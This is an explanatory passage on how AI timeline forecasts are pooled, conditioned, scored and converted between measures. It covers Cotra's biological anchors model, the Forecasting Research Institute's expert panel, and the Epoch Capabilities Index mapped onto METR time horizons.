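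Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, also uses a median, but gives recent forecasts more weight. This keeps the median current, but also means it can move because different people have made forecasts, even if nobody has changed their mind.

### When the average is too cautious

An average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range. Suppose two people start at even odds and each finds an independent piece of evidence that takes them to 70%. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 5.4, and arrive at 84%, whereas any average of the two forecasts is 70%.

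Extremizing is a correction for this. It raises the pooled odds to a power a that is greater than 1:

o′ = o^a

With a = 2, the pooled 70% becomes 84%. But if the two people had read the same report, 70% was already right and a should be 1. The best value of a depends on how much information the forecasters share. Analysts can estimate a from earlier questions that have been answered, but none of those are about the arrival of human-level AI.

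The formula also pushes every forecast away from 50%, which is correct only if people started at 50%. Suppose the two people start at 10%, and each moves to 20% after seeing a separate piece of evidence. Someone with both pieces would give 36%, but extremizing with a = 2 gives 6%. A better version would push forecasts away from the starting point. Forecasters don't agree on the starting point for an event without precedent, so extremizing is hard to defend for the long-range AI questions.

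### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to tell a change of opinion from a change in who was asked. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel consists of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters, who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

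Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel answered a two-part question about AGI. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this, assuming it happens. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the probability at 80%. If it happens, the median expected year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

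Someone quoting the date can easily leave out the assumption that AGI comes at all. The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all. Multiplying these gives a 40% chance by 2050. They also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption, which makes 60% overall. Their unconditional 50% date is therefore somewhere in the late 2050s, though this is approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

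The experts were also forecasting the panel's verdict, which will depend on how panelists interpret the definition as well as on what AI can do. Asking about the panel makes sense because somebody has to decide whether a system has met the definition. But the institute's post gives two versions of that definition. The main text sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of professionals, while a footnote describes a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

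In an earlier question, from 2025, the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI in 2030. Its report at first presented the answers as the scenarios' probabilities, and the institute corrected the wording after critics objected. A panelist who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose a scenario should answer 25%, even if they see no chance that it will win.

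Another of its questions uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the writer Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. Like the Mohs scale of hardness, it gives an order but not the distances between levels. Over nine months, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Concluding that superforecasters changed their minds about twice as much would assume that the levels are equally far apart, which nobody has established. A safer measure is the share of experts who considered level 8 most likely, which rose from 38% to 53%.

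### How good have the forecasts been?

Experts have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 169 forecasters. They included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. The experts gave a probability of 8.6% that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

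One surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43, and people are more likely to publicize the surprising ones. But this one is consistent with the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

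The 2026 panel may be doing so again. When the survey opened in April, METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' figure is close to what METR's older trend predicts. If 1.5 hours doubles every seven months from April, it reaches about 3.4 hours by the end of December, or 5.8 hours with the faster doubling time of 131 days. Further ahead, the experts expected slower progress than either trend implies. They gave an even chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. The seven-month trend reaches eight hours around September 2027.

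We can't tell from these errors how far to move the date for AGI. AI agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks, so someone can underestimate progress on tests and still be right, or even too early, about when AI will outperform professionals in every occupation.

The long-range forecasts have hardly been tested. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022. It didn't arrive, but a forecaster who gives 10% should usually expect that. Testing such forecasts properly requires many separate questions with known answers, and the arrival of human-level AI provides only one question, which is still unresolved.

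### What a thousand opinions are worth

The argument for pooling expert opinions is that they can help answer questions no test can. METR has no task that takes a year, and no count of FLOP gives the chance of a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods adds that governments have to guess at a technology's future when they decide to speed it up or regulate it, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-makers' own. AI Impacts still calls its forecasts rough estimates and advises against acting on the exact numbers.

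Pooling also cancels errors that point in different directions. If one researcher is too impressed by the latest model and another remembers too many broken promises, their average may be better than either forecast. But pooling doesn't cancel errors that everyone shares. If every pair of forecasters has errors with a correlation of ρ, and all are equally accurate, then for reducing error n of them are worth only

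n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With the 1,580 respondents of the latest survey and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about three people. Even with a correlation of 0.05, it is about 20. Nobody knows the true correlation, but AI researchers read the same papers, use the same models and see the same news, so it is unlikely to be close to zero.

Who is asked, and who chooses to answer, can also bias the pool. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Critics of AI Impacts worry instead that people who fear AI are more willing to answer its questions on extinction.

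AI Impacts has fairly good evidence against the critics' claim that people worried about AI risk were more likely to respond. Its invitation doesn't mention risk, and about 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines put the risk at a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. Some groups did respond less often. People whose first degree was from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

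None of these checks covers the people who were hard to invite. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its latest sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. These researchers see new models first, but they also have a financial interest in AI, so adding more of them would bring both better information and another possible bias.

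Close agreement is therefore weak evidence that a pooled forecast is right. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' extinction question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of human researchers' answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. The models' answers are not independent, because the models learned from much of the same text. That text probably includes the published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Models released after early March 2026 agree even more closely than older ones, and Kauk points out that this may be because they share more training data.

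## What does probability mass add, and what must be fixed first?

A median date such as 2047 is one point on a curve that shows how much probability a forecaster gives to each possible date.

Suppose someone puts 10% of their probability mass on an event happening before 2030, 30% on the 2030s, 20% on the 2040s, and 40% on later or never. Density is mass divided by the width of the interval it covers, so the density in the 2030s averages 3 percentage points a year. The cumulative curve adds up the mass up to each date, so it reaches 10% at the start of 2030, 40% at the start of 2040 and 60% at the start of 2050. A quantile is the date at which the curve reaches a given percentage. The median, which is the 50% quantile, is around 2045 if the mass for the 2040s is spread evenly.

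Besides naming an event, the forecaster has to fix a variable, which here is the calendar year but could also be the FLOP in a training run or hours of human task time. People must be able to check later whether the event happened. They would probably disagree about whether "AI becomes as capable as an engineer" had come true. "METR publishes a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours before the end of 2027" is much easier to check, though a careful forecaster would also say what counts if METR changes its tasks or stops publishing.

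### What survives a change of variable

The main advantage of this way of stating beliefs is that quantiles carry over from one variable to another. Suppose that the longest time horizon is 16 hours today and doubles exactly every four months. It then reaches h hours after

t = 4 × log₂(h/16) months

Converting a horizon to a date is a monotone transformation, because a longer horizon always means a later date. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that some event needs a horizon of 167 hours or less, they must also give a 50% chance that it happens within about 14 months, because the two statements describe the same outcomes. The same holds for every other quantile. A forecaster can therefore state quantiles without deciding whether capability grows with hours or with doublings.

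The formula does not convert the mean number of hours into the mean date. If the event is equally likely to need 32 hours or 2,048 hours, the mean is 1,040 hours, which the formula converts to 24 months. But the two possible dates are 4 and 28 months away, so the mean date is 16 months away.

The peak of a density can also move when the variable changes. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on a needed horizon between 20 and 40 hours, and 30% on one between 160 and 320 hours. The density per hour is higher in the first interval, at 1 percentage point compared with about 0.2 in the second. But each interval is one doubling, which takes four months, so the density per month is higher in the second, at 7.5 points compared with 5. The "most likely" date or horizon therefore depends on whether the density is measured per hour or per month, but the median does not.

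### From hours to months

Now suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the event needs a horizon of at most 40 hours (one working week), 50% that it needs at most 167 hours (a working month), and 90% that it needs at most 2,000 hours (about a working year). Each quantile converts to a date separately:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
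|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (10%) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 167 hours (50%) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 2,000 hours (90%) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |

Each column treats the doubling time as known, but it is uncertain. Suppose that 3, 4 and 7 months are equally likely, and that the doubling time is independent of the horizon needed. If we fit a smooth curve through the forecaster's three quantiles, the dates become about 5, 15 and 36 months away. The middle 80% of the probability covers about 30 months, compared with 23 when the doubling time was fixed at four months. The chance of waiting more than 28 months rises from 10% to about 18%.

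Combining the 2,000-hour horizon with the slowest doubling time gives 49 months, which is too late for the new 90% date. A 90% date should leave a 10% chance of a longer wait, but the chance of waiting more than 49 months is only about 3%, because that would require both a very long horizon and slow progress.

Published conversions often give only a single date. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed a doubling time of 170 days and calculated that AIs would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. Four years is about 8.6 doublings, so the implied starting horizon is roughly 26 minutes. The post expresses little confidence in extrapolating that far, partly because growth in compute will probably slow and partly because horizons might start to grow faster than exponentially. Unlike a single date, a distribution over doubling times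 can express both doubts.

### Six guesses about the compute needed

The fullest example of this kind of forecast is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, a draft report from 2020. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how soon to prepare for transformative AI, meaning AI with as much impact as the industrial revolution. In Filan's interview with her, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defines it more precisely as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles in two and a half years rather than 25.

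People could check whether that had happened, but nothing they measured in 2020 showed how close it was. Cotra therefore forecast something more tractable, the year when a developer could afford to train a single model that would be transformative if many copies were put to work. She spread probability over the FLOP this training would take with 2020 methods, which made it a forecast in effective compute.

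She started from the human brain, which a colleague's report estimated to do the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Her central guess was that a transformative model built in 2020 would have to be ten times larger. She lowered the estimate by a factor of ten because the model could be somewhat less capable than a brain, and raised it by a factor of about 100 because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's.

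The brain's speed doesn't settle how much training the model would need. Epoch AI has published a summary of the report, which lists six hypotheses. Cotra gave each of them a weight, and kept 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low:

| Hypothesis about the training needed | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: as much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
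| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 65% for the three neural-network hypotheses together |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | (included above) |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | (included above) |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution: all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these: more than all six suggest | – | 10% |

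The evolution figure assumes that about 10^21 of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any one time, each computing about as fast as a nematode worm. Cotra thought the lifetime figure was far too low, partly because it implied a substantial chance that AI systems of 2020 had already used enough compute.

Cotra told Filan that the whole distribution covered about 22 orders of magnitude. She thought this breadth was more honest than the usual debate, in which some people expected human-level AI any day and others put it about 70 years away. The intermediate hypotheses were reasons to put probability on the decades in between.

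### Two kinds of horizon

The three neural-network hypotheses differ in what Cotra called the effective horizon length. Training repeatedly makes small changes to a model, and the effective horizon length is how much data the model has to process, on average, to determine with a given confidence whether a change made it better or worse. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition and traces the discussion of horizons in AI back to this idea.

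Cotra measured the effective horizon in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in a second, or three to four words of text. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, so its effective horizon is about one subjective second. If a model is learning to run a company and only the annual profit shows whether it did well, the horizon could be a year.

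In simplified form, the compute needed is

training compute = F × H × D

Here F is the FLOP the model uses per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, and D is the number of separate pieces of feedback needed to train the model, which grows with its size. With F and D fixed, training takes 1,000 times more compute if the horizon is 1,000 times longer. Cotra's short horizons run from one subjective second to about 17 minutes, her medium ones up to about 12 days, and her long ones up to about 32 years. She considered H the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

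METR's time horizon and Cotra's effective horizon can both be stated in hours, but the first measures the length of task a finished AI can do, and the second measures how slowly feedback arrives during training. METR's horizon grows as AI becomes more capable, whereas a longer effective horizon increases the compute needed for training. A model trained mainly on next-word prediction could have an effective horizon of seconds and still complete tasks that take people hours.

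The short-horizon hypothesis in Bio Anchors is that a model larger than the brain, trained on quick feedback, would be transformative, with a median estimate of about 10^32 FLOP to train it. This is easy to confuse with a claim about the length of tasks AIs can do. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says that METR's results rule out the "seconds" hypothesis because AIs can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But those results don't test the hypothesis, since the largest training runs are now only a little above 10^26 FLOP. Even if better algorithms have made each FLOP several hundred times more useful since 2020, nobody has come close to the training run it describes.

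### From FLOP to years

To turn compute into dates, Cotra needed to know how much effective compute a developer could afford in each year, C(y). It is the product of how much the developer will spend, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how much further each FLOP goes with better algorithms. The chance that training is affordable by year y is then

P(y) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(C(y))

where wᵢ is the weight on hypothesis i and Fᵢ is its cumulative curve over compute. In a year when C reaches 10^33 FLOP, for instance, the genome hypothesis contributes half of its 10%, the lifetime hypothesis contributes nearly all of its 5%, and the evolution hypothesis contributes almost nothing. This is an arithmetic mean of curves, like the one AI Impacts uses to pool its respondents, except that here the curves belong to hypotheses in one person's head.

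Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years and level off once it had fallen by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the hypothesis. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, but never exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

The model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of being affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The 10% quantile was 2031. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. The 90% quantile fell after 2100, beyond the end of the forecast.

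An affordable training run doesn't guarantee a trained model. Cotra thought the forecasting model's probabilities were too high for early years, because regulation or a shortage of suitable data could cause delays. She thought they were too low for later years, because researchers would probably have found other approaches by then.

Her inputs also left a lot of room for judgment. *Forecasting Transformative AI* includes conservative and aggressive versions alongside the best guess, and *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* sets the three side by side. The median is 2090 in the conservative version and 2040 in the aggressive one. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive version.

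### The number that was wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejected the whole method in an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He didn't think anyone could work out what AI would need from facts about brains and evolution, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that he had once given even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

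The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two assumptions, above all that computing would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that Cotra had spread probability over the compute needed but used single values for key rates, such as the halving time of prices, which made the final distribution too narrow. The worked example above has the same problem when the doubling time is fixed at four months.

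By 2026 it was possible to check these rates. Astral Codex Ten reports a comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to test a 2023 update of Cotra's model by Tom Davidson. The two models had projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. Closing a gap of ten orders of magnitude takes 18 years at the projected rate and a little under ten years at the actual rate. With the new numbers, Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 instead of 2043.

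Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered this to about 1.3 because she expected progress on a transformative model to be harder than progress on a narrow test. Epoch AI's estimate was 3 times a year. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part than on any other, and that many readers would want to change it.

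The biology mattered less than its critics expected. According to the retrospective, removing every hypothesis except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the dates, because the very high and very low guesses roughly cancel. It also says that no change of method on the scale Yudkowsky described has happened yet, although he was right to expect shorter timelines.

The data have refuted an input to the model, so anyone who accepts the rest of it should move its dates earlier. Events haven't refuted the 2050 median itself, since transformative AI hasn't arrived and the shorter dates people now prefer are also forecasts. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, had defended the method more modestly in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the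 method useful for setting limits.

A comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's announcement of the report, defends the framework differently, arguing that someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can still use it by moving their probability mass towards very large amounts of compute and choosing a slower rate of improvement. The framework is therefore useful for laying out a disagreement, but it can't show which view is right because it can express almost any of them.

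### Reading the odds between the dates

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published two years after the report, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She also raised her probability that it arrives by 2036 from 15% to 35%. That roughly triples the odds, so she was treating what she had learned as about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

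Some of this came from new facts. A dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times more computation than she had assumed. A new scaling law pointed the other way, implying that large models needed more data than she had thought. But the first change she listed was to her view of what the event required. She had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, and now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, since the resulting AIs could automate the rest. That easier target seemed to need shorter effective horizons, so her forecast could move even if AI systems had not changed.

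Commenters worked out what her new cumulative figures implied for each period. The last column below gives the chance that transformative AI arrives in a period if it hasn't arrived earlier:

| Period | Probability mass | Per year | If not before |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2026 | 10% | – | 10% |
| 2026–2030 | 5% | 1.3% | 6% |
| 2030–2036 | 20% | 3.3% | 24% |
| 2036–2040 | 15% | 3.8% | 23% |
| 2040–2050 | 10% | 1.0% | 20% |

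One commenter saw no reason for the dip in the late 2020s, and Cotra agreed that the figure for 2026 looked a bit high. Another thought the drop after 2040 was too steep. Cotra replied that spending on AI was rising fast from a low base and couldn't keep doing so, so the yearly chance should fall once spending slows. The commenter accepted this but said the curve should be smoother because nobody can be sure the slowdown will come right around 2040.

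The passage of time also changes a forecast. Suppose someone held Cotra's 2022 odds and learned only that transformative AI hadn't arrived by the end of 2026. They would remove the 10% assigned to the years through 2026 and divide the remaining probabilities by 0.9, which would move the median from 2040 to about 2045. In reality there has been plenty of other news, which can easily outweigh this effect.

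### Never, and only if

A forecaster who thinks an event might not happen puts some mass on "never", so the cumulative curve levels off below 100%. If 20% of the mass is on "never", the 80% quantile is the last one that can have a date, and the mean date doesn't exist.

Cotra's model produces this kind of probability mass by limiting prices and spending. She started from 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which could rise by at most a factor of a million. At that limit, a trillion dollars, or 1% of a $100 trillion economy, would buy 10^35 FLOP. The evolution hypothesis's median requirement of 10^41 FLOP would stay out of reach unless algorithms improved another million-fold. The 10% on "none of these" differs because it covers cases where the requirement is higher than any of the hypotheses imply, and some of those might still be affordable eventually.

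Published forecasts can hide the probability that AI arrives after 2100 or never. Cotra's 2020 model puts about 22% there, and leaving it out and rescaling the rest would move the median from 2052 to about 2046. Another Open Philanthropy model, based on how long people have tried to build such AI without success, gives only about an 18% chance that it arrives by 2100, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. That model therefore has no median date this century, but quoting only its distribution for the cases where AI does arrive could make it look like a confident forecast.

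The rescaled figure is a conditional forecast, a probability that applies only if something else is true. Cotra's report was conditional in another way, because it didn't model outside events that might halt AI research. One commenter on her 2022 update pointed out that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every such forecast would look bad in hindsight for leaving out one of the largest factors. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* treats 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period but puts extra probability mass on later dates to allow for wars, pandemics and unknown problems.

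To convert a forecast that assumes no major slowdown into an unconditional one, a forecaster also needs the chance of a slowdown and the chance of reaching the milestone if one occurs. Suppose the chance of some AI milestone by 2036 is 40% without a major slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%. Two people who report 40% and 31% may therefore hold the same three estimates and differ only in whether their reported figure assumes no slowdown.

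A conditional forecast is also not a prediction of what would happen if someone made the condition true. Governments may be more likely to regulate AI when it is advancing fast. A forecaster could then reasonably give the milestone a higher chance with strict regulation than with none, while believing that regulation slows AI down.

### Keeping score

Once an event has a clear outcome, a scoring rule can grade a forecast of it. The best-known rule is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 50% and 0.30 from saying 100%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and x, the same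 person would expect 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%, so they could improve their expected score by exaggerating.

The logarithmic score, −ln p for an event that happens, is also proper but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Experts had given the AI olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%. Their Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.84 and 0.95, but their logarithmic scores are 2.5 and 3.8.

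The logarithmic score for a whole distribution over dates uses the density at the date the event happened. Changing the variable from months to hours of task time changes that density by the same factor for every forecaster, so their ranking stays the same. Another common rule, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the squared gap between the forecaster's cumulative curve and what happened. It is also proper, but it adds up the gap along the chosen axis, so switching from months to hours can change the ranking.

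Over many questions, forecasters score better if they are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Anyone can be calibrated by giving the long-run average every time, but forecasters score better if they can also tell likely events from unlikely ones. We can't get many questions from the arrival of transformative AI, but people could check the growth rates in Cotra's model within six years. That is a good reason to publish a forecast's parts as well as its result.

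If people disagree about whether an event has happened, they will also disagree about how to score forecasts of it. Suppose someone gave a 20% chance that AGI would exist by October 2026. Their Brier score is 0.64 if the judge is among the 22% of researchers in the Cybernews poll who say AGI already exists, and 0.04 if the judge disagrees. A precise definition removes this problem, but the event may still be the wrong one to forecast. Someone who predicted METR's published horizons almost perfectly for ten years would score just as well even if METR's tasks had nothing to do with useful work.

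## Can one measure be converted into another?

Forecasters often need to estimate one quantity from another. For example, a company may know how much compute it will have in 2028 and want to know how long a task its AI will be able to complete by then. The usual method is to fit a line to data from past models and extend it, but the reliability of the estimate depends on why those models fell on a line.

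Many of these conversions use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from its results on many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues introduced the method in the December 2025 paper where they estimated a roughly sixfold yearly gain from better training methods.

### Joining tests that no model has taken in full

The method assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

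Here C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. METR's formula for time horizons has the same form, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, while Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores.

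The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 35 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating models whose capability is close to the benchmarks' difficulty, but worse at separating models further from it.

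Overlapping results let us compare models that took different tests. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model P scores 73% on the easier test, so its capability is 1. It scores 27% on the harder test, so that test's difficulty is 2. Model Q took only the harder test and scored 73%, so its capability is 3, and the formula predicts a score of 95% on the easier one. In practice, a computer adjusts every C, D and α together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

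The scale's zero and the size of its steps are conventions. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, because capability and difficulty enter the prediction only as C − D. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the first scale and 150 on the second, so its score is about 1.4 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the first and 1.15 times on the second. Neither ratio measures how many times more capable GPT-5 is.

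### Where the equal steps come from

The two versions of the index agree on which differences are equal, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. In its FAQ, Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It calls absolute values meaningless and warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. But it holds that a steeper trend in the index means faster progress, which is true only if each point represents the same amount of progress.

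The equal steps come from the assumed curve. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a model that starts at 50% and gains one unit of capability at a time scores 73%, then 88%, then 95%. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability, the same four scores would show progress slowing sharply, from a first gain of 23 percentage points to a last gain of 7.

Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, in place of the S-curve. The line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve, so the data give little reason to prefer either.

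Using many benchmarks reduces the effect of the choice of curve. A model near the top of one benchmark is often in the middle of another, where the two curves nearly agree. The choice therefore matters more for the gap between two neighbouring models than for the trend over several years. The index is also robust to changes in the data. Ho and colleagues removed benchmarks at random 100 times, and in 95 of those runs the yearly gain in capability stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units, close to their main estimate of 0.55.

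These checks still depend on the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in difficulty and slope. If each benchmark could have its own shape, a statistician could stretch any part of the capability scale, reshape the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores, so only the order of the models would be fixed. The assumption is strong for benchmarks as different as visual puzzles and programming jobs, especially since people keep designing new benchmarks to separate the current models.

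A step on the index also does not multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark, because the benchmarks' slopes differ. An increase of five points multiplies the odds by about 1.5 on WeirdML and by about 2.9 on ARC-AGI. On the scale that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's tasks, equal steps do multiply the odds by the same factor.

People's impressions of progress, which could provide an independent check on the index, don't match it well. In a fit that includes older models, a version of GPT-3 scores 1.01 on the original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.62 and GPT-5 scores 2.61. The second jump is about 1.6 times as large as the first, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that many people found it less impressive. They suggest that people had grown used to the many models released in between, and warn that the scores of the oldest models are unreliable. Both explanations are plausible,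 but anyone who uses them to dismiss the mismatch can't also cite impressions as evidence for the scale.

### From index points to hours

A score of 2.65 tells a manager very little, so Ho and colleagues looked for a way to express the index in human time. They took the models for which METR had published a time horizon, fitted a line to about 60% of them, and checked it on the rest:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

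Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to ln 2/3.69, or about 0.19 units of capability. To check the unit of time, we can put in GPT-5's score of 2.65. The result is 181, which makes sense only as minutes, since METR's estimates for GPT-5 are 137 minutes on its old tasks and 214 on its new ones. The formula does fairly well on other models too:

| Model | Capability (C) | Horizon from the formula | METR, January 2026 |
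|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85) on the models held back for checking. That leaves a typical error of about 39% of the spread in that logarithm (√0.15 ≈ 0.39). If the horizons in a group typically differ from the average by a factor of four, the formula's estimates will have a typical error of a factor of about 1.7.

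The index predicts horizons better than most single benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues had enough data to test 18 benchmarks, and the median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, which consists of hard science questions, had an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath, which consists of very hard maths problems, reached 0.97, but with data from only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than always guessing the average, which is surprising because it is a software benchmark and METR's tasks are mostly software too.

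Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the largest prediction error in the table, probably because the index reduces each model to one number, while developers emphasize different skills. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall scores predict, and worse on GeoBench, which tests working out where a photo was taken. Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. A model that is unusually good at software will have a longer horizon on METR's tasks than its index score implies.

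A converted forecast is easy to misread. Ho and colleagues projected a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028 and gave the matching time horizon as 17 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours at 4.4 and about 2,800 hours at 4.5, a figure they use elsewhere in the paper. The 2,800 hours equal 17 weeks only if a week has 168 hours. Most people think of a long task in 40-hour working weeks, which would make 2,800 hours about 70 weeks.

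When Epoch launched the index, it said that a gain of about five points on the present scale had corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon. The original formula gives a similar figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the present scale and either 0.84 or 0.68 units apart on the old one, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used. The formula therefore makes one doubling worth 4.5 or 5.5 points. Epoch doesn't specify a success rate, but Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the same rule of thumb for the 80% horizon. That is plausible because METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

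The rule also converts growth in the index into a doubling time. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has been rising by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. At five points per doubling, the horizon doubles every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate and every 4.3 months at Epoch's.

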